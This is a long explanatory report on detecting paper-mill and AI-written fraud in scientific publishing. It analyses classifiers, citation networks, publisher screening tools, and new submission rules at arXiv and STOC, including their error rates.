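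The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for articles that drew comments on PubPeer. The team also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In total, 45 editors failed at least one of these tests. They made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Of the 45, 25 had also written articles that the journal later retracted. Members of one group, based in four countries and active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their submissions to each other.

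The 30.2% figure partly reflects the method, which selects editors with many retractions. A journal that distrusts an editor may also recheck everything that editor accepted. *PLOS ONE* retracted more than half of the articles this group had accepted, with nearly identical notices. The group's habit of handling one another's papers is stronger evidence, although authors could recommend editors, so some of it may have been innocent. The team could reliably identify only 8.8% of the journal's authors, so it probably missed some connections.

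In a second analysis, the team used PubPeer reports of duplicated images to link papers that shared an image. This produced a network of 2,213 papers with 4,188 links. Papers in the same cluster tended to come out at about the same time and from the same few publishers, as one would expect if a mill used one stock of images for a batch of papers and placed the batch with a cooperative editor. If the mill had generated a new image for each paper, these links would not exist.

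Taking journals off an index doesn't seem to stop the trade. A business called ARDA advertises journals in which it guarantees publication. The team used archived copies of its website to trace the growth of its list from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024. Of the 39 Scopus journals it listed in 2020, Scopus later removed 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA dropped a group of them in May 2021 and added others. The journals it listed published many articles far outside their subjects, including one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

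At the doubling times the team estimated, suspected mill papers increase 16-fold over six years, while retractions increase only 3.5-fold. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers, and the team expects about a quarter to be retracted in the end. The suspected papers come from lists that experts compiled mostly by looking for content that papers unexpectedly shared. If mills use AI to make every paper different, the lists could stop growing while the fraud continues.

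### Citations as part of the deal

Mills also sell citations, which remain visible in reference lists. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleagues examined 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact cancer journals. *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍* (许, 2026) reports that a text classifier flagged 4,085 of them as similar to retracted mill papers. The flagged papers had up to twice as many citations as the others, and the gap was biggest in the first few years after publication. They also tended to cite other flagged papers. In two of the journals, flagged papers accounted for 57% of the citations. Barnett thinks customers who buy a paper get the citations as part of the deal.

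Adam Day, founder of the data company Clear Skies, pointed out that the classifier is known to flag genuine papers. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 may well be genuine, but that this would not change the overall pattern in such a large sample. That is right if the errors are random, since they would then only make the two groups look more alike, but not if the classifier tends to flag honest papers on fashionable genes, because such papers naturally cite each other and attract many citations. The suspect papers had high citations but low readership, which counts against this explanation because fashionable papers should have plenty of readers.

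A text classifier chose the suspect papers, so this study doesn't show that citation evidence would still work if mills wrote better. Testing that would require finding the citation rings from the reference lists alone before looking at the text.

### What better writing tools would change

*Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) argues that a convincing mill paper needs a made-up group of coauthors as well as made-up content, and that investigators should look for these groups. A chatbot can write the paper, but it can't give strangers a history of working together. A mill could make the coauthors more plausible by selling each paper only to people from one field and university, but it would then have fewer possible buyers.

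Journals already act on such evidence. *Science of the Total Environment*, an Elsevier journal, retracted 165 papers in the first nine months of 2026, most of them over suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). Submission records can also help identify paper mills' work. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, investigated Tanu.pro, a large European mill that creates a new email address for each paper, often with a country that doesn't match where the author works.

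Some sellers already make themselves harder to follow. After researchers exported the messages from one Indian mill's Telegram channel, its owner switched off the export function. Mills also change a paper's text after advertising it, to protect their clients, and with a language model this takes almost no effort. Other sellers approach people privately, so outsiders may never see an offer they could match to a published paper. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) describes an unexpected email that offered coauthorship to the computer scientist Richard Fateman in August 2026.

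But paper mills need customers to be able to find them. Journalists at Novaator, the science desk of Estonia's public broadcaster, found contact details for seven mills in adverts in Facebook groups. They messaged the mills on WhatsApp and had offers within half an hour, one of them for $800, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). Many mills may not bother to hide, because exposure seems to do buyers little harm. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed 278 authors from a network that became public in 2022 and found that more than 90% of them continued to publish.

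The more serious problem is that a researcher with a chatbot may not need a mill. Someone who invents a study alone places no advert, pays no one and has no strangers as coauthors. Mills will probably keep some customers because they can still sell things a chatbot can't provide, such as a cooperative editor or a supply of citations. But anyone whose AI-written paper can get through honest peer review has no reason to pay them. An AI system that produces unsound research inside a laboratory also leaves no sale to trace, so investigators would have to examine the work itself.

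## Classifiers run over the whole published literature

Adverts and editors' records cover only a small part of the literature, but nearly every biomedical paper has a title and an abstract in PubMed, a free public database. In a study published in January 2026, Scancar and colleagues ran a text classifier over 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged almost one in ten as similar to papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products. The classifier uses no images, data or author lists, so the value of a flag depends entirely on which texts it was trained to tell apart.

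### Training on 2,202 retracted papers

The team started from the Retraction Watch database, which lists "Paper Mill" as a reason for retracting 5,657 papers in PubMed. Of these, 2,202 were about cancer and still had their original abstracts. Many dealt with microRNAs or long non-coding RNAs, molecules that help regulate genes. The most common publisher was Wiley, through Hindawi.

The classifier also needed examples of honest papers, but no list of those exists. A random selection of cancer papers would have included undetected mill papers, so the team took its 2,202 controls from sources where it expected few. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, whose cancer papers in the database include no mill retractions. Another third came from *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, which are among the most selective journals in biology. To keep the model from learning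 to recognise Chinese authors' English, the team added 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 papers that Chinese institutions had published in the same four journals. It dropped any control that had drawn a complaint on PubPeer.

The classifier is a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and some abstracts are longer, so the team split each title and abstract into sentences. They gave every sentence the label of its paper, which meant that even a commonplace remark about lung cancer in a mill paper counted as a mill sentence. The trained model estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a mill, and the paper's score is the average over its sentences. One odd sentence therefore has little effect on the score. The model flags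 papers that score above a threshold, which the team chose to keep false alarms rare.

On 551 papers that the team had kept out of training, the model flagged 239 of 276 mill papers (87%) and cleared 263 of 275 controls (96%). In a second test, it flagged 87% of 3,094 papers that sleuths had listed because of manipulated images, and cleared 99% of 3,100 new controls. The second result is good evidence that the model can recognise mill papers that people found by other means. A press release from Barnett's university, QUT (2026), says the model identified suspicious papers 91% of the time, but that figure is the share of all papers, including controls, that it classified correctly in the first test.

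### How many of the 261,245 flags are right

The model flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 papers, or 9.87%. With 87% sensitivity, the results to expect from such a screen are as follows:

| True share of mill papers | Specificity | Papers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 12.3% | 71% |
| 10% | 99% | 9.6% | 91% |
| 3% | 96% | 6.5% | 40% |
| 3% | 99% | 3.6% | 73% |

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the flags are right, assuming that 10% of papers come from paper mills and that the model has the lower specificity. But under those assumptions the model should have flagged 12.3% of the papers, clearly more than it did. Either there are fewer mill papers than they assumed or the model raises fewer false alarms.

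Instead of assuming a prevalence, one can work backwards from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 96% specificity this gives (0.0987 − 0.04) / 0.83, or about 7%, and 62% of the flags would be correct. With 99% specificity it gives about 10%, and 91% would be correct. Between 24,000 and 98,000 of the flagged papers would then be honest. The study's confidence interval for the flagged share is only 9.83% to 9.90%, but it covers chance variation in the sample of papers and leaves out the test's errors, which matter far more.

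An earlier estimate put mill papers at 3% of papers in biology and medicine. If the share were the same in cancer research, the model's specificity would have to be about 92.5% to produce so many flags, and only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. The 3% figure is probably too low for cancer research, because the research is easy to fake and its authors are under heavy pressure to publish.

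The flagged share also limits the false-alarm rate, because a model that flags 1% of a group of papers can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the honest ones. The model flagged about 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s, so its specificity for those papers must be around 99% or better. It flagged 2% of American papers, so its specificity for them must be at least about 98%. Even so, if it wrongly flags 1% of honest American papers, about half of the 10,511 American papers it flagged are honest.

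The low flag rate for old papers is less reassuring about recent ones. Scancar and colleagues note that most of their training papers appeared between 2013 and 2023, so the model may not recognise older writing. Hardly anyone was working on microRNAs in 2000, for example. An honest 2018 paper about a microRNA in stomach cancer looks much more like the training examples, so we can't infer from the flag rate in the early 2000s how often the model wrongly flags such a paper.

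The share of papers flagged varied widely among journals and publishers. At Verduci Editore, an Italian publisher, the model flagged 67% of the cancer papers, all from one journal. It flagged about 10% at each of Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, but these publishers are so large that together they account for 41% of all flags. In the top 10% of journals by impact factor, the share flagged reached nearly 12% in 2022. Even if a substantial minority of the flags are wrong, editors can't assume the problem is confined to obscure journals.

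### Chinese papers and elite controls

The model flagged 36% of the cancer papers from Chinese institutions, and these make up 68% of all its flags. In responses on the *BMJ*'s website in April and May 2026, readers objected that the training data were skewed towards China and that the controls came from an elite. They also worried about authors who are not native English speakers. If most of the paper-mill examples come from Chinese hospitals and most of the genuine ones from Scandinavia or *Cell*, a model can score well by recognising modest Chinese laboratory studies, whether or not they are fabricated.

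Scancar and colleagues had discussed this risk in the paper and gave two replies based on the model's errors. The model wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls across the two tests. And 90% of the mill papers it missed had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. They argue that a model biased against Chinese authors would not miss so many of these papers.

The second reply is weaker than it looks. Only mill papers can be missed, so the misses should be compared with mill papers alone. Half of the test papers were mill papers and very few of the controls were Chinese, so an overall Chinese share of 47% means that roughly nine in ten mill papers were Chinese, about the same share as among the misses. The model therefore seems to have missed Chinese and other mill papers at similar rates, but this is not evidence of how it treats genuine Chinese papers.

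The false alarm count has a similar problem, because the controls included almost no ordinary Chinese papers. The model may do worse on the nearest substitutes, the Taiwanese and Chinese controls in the first test. In that test, it wrongly flagged 12 of all 275 controls. In the second test, where the controls came from the Nordic countries and the four elite journals, it wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100, a much lower rate. If the Nordic and elite controls in the first test had the same error rate as those in the second, they would account for only one or two of the 12 errors. The other ten or so would come from roughly 88 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, a false alarm rate of about 12%.

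This is guesswork from small numbers, and the two sets of controls may differ in other ways. But if the classifier really does flag 12% of honest Chinese papers, nearly a third of Chinese cancer papers would still come from mills, so the broad finding would hold. About 40,000 of the flagged Chinese papers, or nearly one in four, would be honest, though, which is a serious matter for the researchers who wrote them.

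Some evidence supports the flags. The team ran the model on 873 cancer papers in which Byrne's group and others had found wrong gene sequences or unverifiable cell lines, and it flagged 72% of them without any information about these errors. The evidence lacks a comparison with papers on similar genes, from similar hospitals and years, whose reagents are correct. If the model flagged 60% of those as well, the 72% would be only weak support for the flags.

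Scancar and colleagues suggest verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand. This would probably settle the question, but outsiders can't do it alone because the team keeps the model and its code private so that mills can't use them to test their manuscripts. In the journal's editorial on the study, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpts, Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina say only that large-scale detection "might be feasible", which seems about right.

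### Controls from the same journal

Another way to choose controls is to pair each fraudulent paper with an honest-looking one from the same journal and year. Then a classifier can't succeed by telling *Cell* apart from a Hindawi journal. David Markowitz, who studies language and deception at Michigan State University, used this design in October 2026.

Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, began with 16,663 retraction notices for papers published since 2013. Two language models classified each notice by whether it described fraud, such as invented data or manipulated images. They disagreed on only 297 notices, which a third model classified. This left 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. He could obtain the full text of 800 of them and of a control paper for each. In 98% of cases, the control was on a similar topic.

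His main hypothesis came from research on company reports, which found that firms with something to hide tend to write less clearly. He combined five measures into an index of obscure writing: more jargon, more abstract wording, more causal words such as "because", fewer positive words and lower readability. The fraudulent papers scored higher on the index, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. However, the fraudulent papers were easier to read than the controls, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

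A classifier using only the five measures sorted 60.7% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with more than 100 word categories reached 71.6%, and one that used individual words and word pairs reached 75.6%. The word-category model correctly classified 75% of the fraudulent papers and 68% of the others. If one paper in ten were fraudulent, only about 21% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent, which is too few for an editor to use it to screen submissions.

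Strict matching may not explain the whole gap between the cancer model's 91% accuracy and Markowitz's roughly 76%, because the two studies differ in other ways. Scancar and colleagues looked for mill papers, which often follow a template. Markowitz included any data fraud, even a single invented result in an otherwise genuine career, which has no template to detect. Some of his controls may also be undetected frauds, particularly in journals with many retractions. Still, his results give good reason to think that some of the cancer model's success comes from differences in journal and topic.

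The fraudulent papers contained noticeably fewer adjectives, which accounted statistically for 86% of their higher obscurity score. Markowitz suggests that people describe events that never happened in less detail. This is plausible, but counting adjectives is a crude way to measure detail, and authors can easily ask a chatbot to add some. The odds of coming with open data were also about 63% lower for fraudulent papers than for the controls, and improving the writing style doesn't change that.

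### Why the flags fell after 2022

The number of flagged cancer papers grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022 and then declined slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that the decline may have occurred because publishers had started to succeed against paper mills, because the mills had changed their templates once they had AI, or because PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

Late listing would reduce the number of flagged papers but not their percentage, unless PubMed lists mill papers later than others. According to QUT, the percentage also peaked in 2022, at over 16%, so late listing is probably not the main reason for the decline.

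Publishers made some routes to publication harder, as Wiley did at Hindawi. If that explains the fall, the fall should be largest at publishers that tightened their checks.

A change of templates would look the same in the totals. If the model catches 87% of mill papers and has 96% specificity, a flagged share of 16% means that about 14.5% of papers come from mills. If the mills rewrote their abstracts so that the model caught only 70% of them, the flagged share would drop to 13.5% even if the number of mill papers stayed the same. A mill that asks a chatbot for a new abstract each time may have no template left to detect. Someone could test for this by collecting mill papers from 2023 and 2024 that investigators identified through adverts or images, and checking whether the model catches a smaller share of them than of older ones. The existing test sets can't be used to check this because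 they contain few recent papers. The retracted papers peak in 2022 and the sleuths' list in 2019–2020.

Retraining the model every year would not solve the problem, because retractions come late. Retraction Watch reports that *Bioengineered* stopped taking submissions in July 2025, so the papers the journal retracted in October 2026 can only show how mills wrote more than a year earlier. A classifier trained on retractions always learns from old methods, and if mills change their methods faster than journals retract papers, it will be weakest at detecting the current ones.

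Retractions are also a skewed sample of actual fraud. Retraction Watch assigns the "Paper Mill" label based on its reading of a publisher's notice, and publishers differ widely in how they investigate. Hindawi's papers dominate the training data because Wiley retracted them in bulk, while a mill that its publishers never investigated adds nothing to the data. Three journals are already trying out the classifier. If journals use it to decide which papers to investigate, the next round of retractions will consist largely of papers like the ones it already detects.

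For the same reason, nobody knows the model's sensitivity to mill papers that have escaped notice. The 87% comes from papers that someone had already caught. If the model catches only half of the uncaught papers, and these make up most mill papers, the flagged share of 9.87% would mean roughly 13% to 18% of cancer papers come from mills. Correcting for false alarms would lower the estimate and accounting for mill methods the model hasn't seen would raise it, but we have no good measurement of either.

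### Counting what suddenly became common

Some screens of the literature need no examples of past fraud. They look for features that are more common in recent papers than the earlier trend would predict. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) used this method to estimate how many abstracts had been written or edited with a language model.

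For each word, they calculated the share of PubMed abstracts that contained it each year. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share in 2024, then subtracted the prediction from the real figure. If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, the prediction for 2024 is 1.3%. If it actually appeared in 4%, the excess is 2.7 percentage points. If chatbots are the only reason for the jump, at least 2.7% of abstracts were written or edited with one. The true share is higher, because many chatbot-edited abstracts don't contain that word. Combining many such words gives a higher minimum.

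Their minimum for 2024 was 13.5% of biomedical abstracts, and around 40% for some combinations of field, country and journal. "Delves" was about 28 times as common as predicted. New words also spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they were mostly nouns related to the disease. The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on anything, so a new research topic can't easily explain them. Liang and colleagues, who model the whole mix of words instead of picking out unusual ones, found signs of language models in up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. Both estimates are now two years old, and the share today is probably much higher.

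The method works only for large groups of papers. People wrote "delves" before ChatGPT existed, so a single abstract containing the word could easily have been written entirely by a human. Like any check for machine-written text, the method also can't distinguish frauds from honest researchers who wanted better English. Its minimum estimate of AI use can fall while actual use rises, because authors who have heard that "delves" looks suspicious can delete it.

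Invented references are easier to interpret. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* covers a study that checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046, spread over 2,810 papers, whose titles match no existing publication. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference in 2023, and about one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles had the highest rate. When the automated system called a reference invented, it was right 91% of the time. That is high accuracy for a fault found in about one reference in 24,000, and it is possible because a cited article either exists or doesn't. An invented reference can come from a paper mill, a deliberate fraud or an author who trusted a chatbot, and a system that looks up its references before using them won't leave this trace.

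### Real data and formulaic papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, examines and interviews several thousand Americans a year, and anyone can download the results. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used the survey to link a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single illness. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The authors suspect that AI tools and paper mills caused much of the growth.

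Most illnesses have many causes, so studying one factor at a time can easily mislead. A worse problem is the number of combinations someone can try. Among 1,000 pairs of unrelated measurements, about 50 will look connected at the usual 5% significance level, and each of those 50 could become a paper. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when more tests are run. Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28 published links with depression, and only 13 remained significant. Some papers also used only certain years of the survey without explanation, and being able to choose the years gives researchers more chances to find a link.

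*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, warns that mills now exploit open data, which the scientific community promoted partly as a defence against fraud. It is concerned with invented or altered data that AI makes look realistic. The NHANES papers, however, use real survey data, and another researcher who repeats the reported analysis may well get the same result. To judge that result, a reader would need to know how many other combinations the authors tried first, which papers normally leave out.

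## Screening and submission rules at journals, conferences and preprint servers

Almost all the methods described so far work on published papers. Large publishers now also run automated checks on submitted manuscripts, so that fewer bad ones reach reviewers. Because AI has made papers so easy to write, some conferences and preprint servers have begun to restrict what people may submit, or to ask authors to show that they understand their own work.

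### What happens to a manuscript on arrival

Many publishers screen manuscripts through the STM Integrity Hub, which STM, the publishers' trade association, launched in 2022. The Hub connects to the software editors use to handle submissions and runs each manuscript through tools built by publishers and specialist companies.

Paper mills often submit the same manuscript to more than one journal at once, and one tool checks for these duplicates. Editors used to have no way of seeing what was under review at another publisher. A pilot that began in October 2023 was the first to compare manuscripts across publishers while keeping them confidential, according to Library Learning Space's *Pilot program will detect duplicate submissions that may indicate paper mill activity* (2023). Publishers that use the check estimate that about half of the duplicates come from mills, Joris Van Rossum of STM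 told the science writer Nina Notman. The rest presumably come from impatient authors. Most journals forbid simultaneous submission, so editors can reject a duplicate without determining whether it came from a mill.

Other tools check whether the authors' institutions and email domains are real, what the authors have published and whether journals have retracted any of it. A real name proves little, since mills also use stolen identities (Graf, 2022, *Tackling paper mills and bogus research*). An honest author may also look suspicious because they have no earlier publications and use a private email address. The tools also check that the cited articles exist and fit the topic, and that not too many are by the author or one small group.

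Publishers then check the text and images. Besides the usual plagiarism software, Springer Nature has tools that detect nonsense text and duplicated or altered images, and in July 2025 it added one for tortured phrases. Frontiers, another large publisher, trained a face-recognition algorithm to find pictures of faces and tattoos, which may require a patient's consent. Some tools try to detect AI-written text, but Marie Soulière of Frontiers told Notman that adding a few typos is almost always enough to evade them.

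Some systems show the editor a separate red, amber or green rating for each check. Others, such as the Papermill Alarm from the company Clear Skies, combine the results into one score. Staff at the publisher then reject the manuscript, investigate it or send it to reviewers.

Each additional tool also adds false alarms. Suppose a journal runs 20 tools, each of which wrongly flags 1% of honest manuscripts, and their errors are unrelated. About 18% of honest manuscripts would get at least one flag. If staff only check manuscripts with two or more flags, the figure drops to 1.7%, but they miss every paper-mill manuscript that only one tool flags. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on how the publisher combines the results, and outsiders know less about this than about any other part of the system.

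### A thousand interceptions a month

STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), published in January, reports on this work. More than 35 publishers were using the Hub to screen about 125,000 papers a month, and they intercepted roughly 1,000 of them, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). STM (2026) said at the report's launch that it had commissioned the work from a consultancy, which interviewed 18 experts at 13 organisations. The report is therefore largely the industry's account of its own work. STM calls the 1,000 papers "suspected" mill submissions, though newspapers tend to describe them as the work of mills. Nobody has published a follow-up of what they turned out to be.

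The reported number of interceptions has hardly changed as the Hub has grown. In September 2025, STM (2025) reported 15 tools, 125,000 papers a month and about 1,000 interceptions a month. By June 2026 the Hub had 20 tools, more than 50 publishers and 200,000 papers a month, but STM still put interceptions at about 1,000. The share of papers intercepted had therefore fallen from 0.8% to 0.5%. The publishers that joined later may attract fewer mills, or the mills may have learned to pass the checks or avoid the Hub's members. STM may also not have updated a round number. The first explanation would be harmless and the second rather worrying, but a monthly count can't distinguish between them.

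Even if all 1,000 interceptions in June had been mistakes, the Hub would have stopped only about 0.5% of honest manuscripts. But the count doesn't show how many of them were mistakes.

It is harder to tell how many mill papers get through. Adam Day, who runs Clear Skies, says that about one paper in 50 has patterns typical of a mill. If that held for the manuscripts in the Hub, there would have been 2,500 mill papers a month in 2025 and 4,000 in June 2026. The Hub's 1,000 interceptions a month, even if all were correct, would have caught 40% of them in 2025 and 25% in June 2026. Day sells a detector and his figure is rough, so these percentages mainly show that the Hub could intercept 1,000 papers a month and still miss many.

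A mill whose manuscript fails at one journal can also send it to a publisher that doesn't use the Hub. At the June rate, the Hub screens 2.4 million manuscripts a year. The world's journals and conferences published 6.3 million papers in 2025, by STM's count, and must have received many more. According to the January report, only a limited proportion of the thousands of publishers take part. Nobody knows how many of the intercepted papers later appeared in another journal.

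Publishers joined the Hub at different times, so they could use existing data to compare the papers each of them accepted just before and just after joining. They could identify mill papers from adverts or duplicated images, independently of the Hub's tools. They could also investigate a random sample of the manuscripts that passed every check, which is the only direct way to measure what the tools miss.

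### Why publishers keep their detectors secret

Publishers and vendors don't reveal exactly how their tools work, to keep paper mills from revising a manuscript until it passes. This secrecy only slows the mills down, because a mill that submits hundreds of manuscripts will notice which kinds get rejected immediately.

The drawback is that outsiders can't measure the tools' error rates. Day says machine learning reduces the Papermill Alarm's false positives, and Cactus Communications, a rival company, says it examines 25 elements of each paper. Both claims may be true, but neither comes with test results that an editor could use to choose between the products.

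Springer Nature's phrase tool shows how little a publisher may disclose about its screening. In *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025), the company announced that it would withdraw a submission if the tool found "a number of" odd phrases. It mentioned several rounds of testing but didn't give the number of phrases or any error rate. The threshold matters because the most common phrase on the tool's list, "surface region" for "surface area", appears in some 42,500 published papers. Secrecy also helps the company less than usual, because it built the tool on the public list from the Problematic Paper Screener, and a paper mill can search its own manuscripts for the same phrases before submitting them.

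A wrongly flagged author can answer a specific concern, such as a duplicated image or a reference the editor can't find, by sending the original file or a copy of the cited article. But a combined score from a secret method gives the author nothing to rebut, and an editor who wants to protect the method may not mention the score at all. Submitting the manuscript elsewhere may not help either, because publishers in the Hub share tools, and whatever caused the first false alarm can easily cause another.

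A publisher can keep a screening method secret and still publish its error rate, as Scancar and colleagues did with their cancer classifier. Ideally, an outside group would choose the papers used to test it.

Some checks would not need to be secret. Chris Graf, who leads research integrity at Springer Nature, told Times Higher Education that publishers are talking to makers of western blot machines to help verify results. If such a machine attached a digital signature to every image, forgers who knew exactly how the check worked still could not sign a picture the machine had not taken. They could, however, run the wrong sample through a real machine.

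Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, thinks better tools won't save a system that has more papers than it can review. He wants journals to publish fewer peer-reviewed papers and researchers to make more use of preprint servers, which post papers without peer review. But preprint servers have too many submissions as well.

### arXiv and review papers

arXiv is the main preprint server for computer science, mathematics and physics. Volunteer experts moderate the submissions, with some help from automatic classifiers. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take review, survey and position papers that had not already been published elsewhere. Its administrators said that language models had produced a flood of such papers, but they gave no figures.

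Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested whether AI text is concentrated in review papers (including surveys and position papers). They had a language model separate reviews from other papers using titles and abstracts, and checked its labels against papers they had labelled by hand. They then estimated the share of AI-written abstracts in each group with two detectors. The Alpha estimator compares how often certain adjectives occur and works only on groups of papers. Pangram, a commercial product, classifies each text separately.

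To measure false alarms, they ran both detectors on papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none. The Alpha estimator put the share of AI-written papers at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for others, so it evidently mistakes the ordinary style of a review for machine text. Without a correction, it would have greatly overstated the share of AI-written reviews.

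With the correction, the estimates for 2025 were as follows:

| AI-written abstracts in computer science, 2025 | Review papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha estimator, corrected | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |

arXiv was therefore right that reviews contain more AI text. But there were only about 12,000 reviews that year, compared with 141,000 other papers. Elazar and Antoniak put the number of AI-written papers at 4,783 reviews and 26,801 others, or almost six of the others for each review. (Multiplying the Pangram percentages by the totals gives somewhat higher numbers and a similar ratio.)

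One can treat the rule as a crude test that flags every review as AI-written. On these figures, if arXiv had refused every review in 2025, it would have removed about 15% of AI-written papers (the test's sensitivity), but 60% of the papers it refused would have been written by people (a positive predictive value of 40%).

The restriction also affects some fields more than others. Reviews make up 49% of the papers in arXiv's section on computers and society but only about 2% in computer vision. Among papers that the index OpenAlex files under "safety research", the share is almost 60%, the highest of any topic. These percentages overstate the share of papers lost, because arXiv still accepts reviews that a journal or conference has published. But a think piece on AI policy may never go to a journal, and its authors can no longer post it where most of their colleagues would have seen it.

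This evidence doesn't quite settle whether the rule makes sense. Elazar and Antoniak could study only the papers that arXiv posted, because their requests for data on all submissions were unsuccessful. If moderators had been rejecting large numbers of worthless AI-written reviews, those papers would have taken up the volunteers' time without appearing in the study. Also, a paper with an AI-written abstract isn't always AI-written throughout. When the team ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them. Apparently, many authors had used a chatbot for the abstract and written most of the rest themselves.

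### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee worries more about papers whose authors don't understand them than about fraud. AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without knowing the field or why anyone cares about the problem. Such a paper may well be correct, but its author can't answer questions at the conference, and many such papers would leave the committee no time to discuss any of them properly.

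STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out why the theory conference's committee adopted new rules for 2027. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions had just grown by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at ICLR, a big machine-learning conference. After long debates, the 99 committee members voted for the new rules, which they describe as experiments.

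Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, which reverses a 2023 move to anonymous review. Submissions are public, partly so that reviewers can use a chatbot without leaking a confidential manuscript. Authors may use AI too, if they disclose it. At least one author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible and human. An author who doesn't upload a video counts as having withdrawn the paper. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This fits awkwardly with the committee's assurance that it still mainly evaluates the paper. But a reviewer who might otherwise have to study a long proof can quickly learn from a bad talk that nobody can explain it.

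A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of understanding because the audience can't ask questions. Authors can have an AI explain the proof, prepare the slides and draft a script. An author who learns enough this way to give a clear talk has arguably done what the committee wanted. The video doesn't show whether the proof is right, since people can give excellent talks about theorems that later turn out to be false.

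In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, the main worry about the video is that it will count against non-native English speakers. The five-paper limit could also hurt students whose adviser works on many papers, because a sixth student may have to leave out a joint paper.

Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, wonders why STOC asks about AI use if the answer won't affect its decision. If disclosure can't hurt a submission, authors have no reason to lie, but reviewers also seem to have no use for the information. The committee could still use the disclosures later, if they are honest, to check whether papers with heavy AI use contained more errors, or whether their authors gave worse talks.

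In November 2026 STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. STOC might have received even more without the limits, so the increase doesn't show that they failed. If submissions had grown as fast as at ITCS, STOC would have received about 1,330, and the rules would seem to have had no effect. If they had tripled, as at ICLR, it would have received 2,400, and the rules would have kept about 700 papers away. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, and perhaps many more without new rules. The deadlines for SODA and ITCS were earlier in a year when AI models improved quickly, so their growth may be a poor guide to what would have happened at STOC.

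A limit of five affects only people who would otherwise have submitted six or more papers. Some people are at the limit, including one researcher who appears on five consecutive entries near the top of the list. But if most of the growth came from people with one or two papers each, no limit of this kind could have prevented it. The list predates the video deadline of 16 November, so fewer papers may be under review than it shows. Even if the number has fallen, the committee won't know which rule reduced it, because all of the rules apply to every paper. It could learn more next time by varying one rule at random, for instance by asking only a randomly chosen half of the authors for a video.

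The videos for 1,665 submissions would total almost 700 hours. If each paper needs three reviews, each member of a 99-person committee has to provide or arrange about 50 reviews, compared with 24 for 800 papers.

### Three papers per candidate

Researchers write so many papers partly because employers count them. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats the saying that deans can't read but can count, and adds that too many computer scientists count as well. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand this work, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains it at a blackboard. A chalk talk is a harder test than STOC's video because the audience can interrupt.

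The other ways of finding out what a candidate contributed are getting worse. Theory papers list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. Fortnow expects authors to word AI disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge people. Recommendation letters used to help, but many now seem to be AI-written too. An AI system could interview candidates about their papers, though Fortnow suspects departments would feel uneasy about it.

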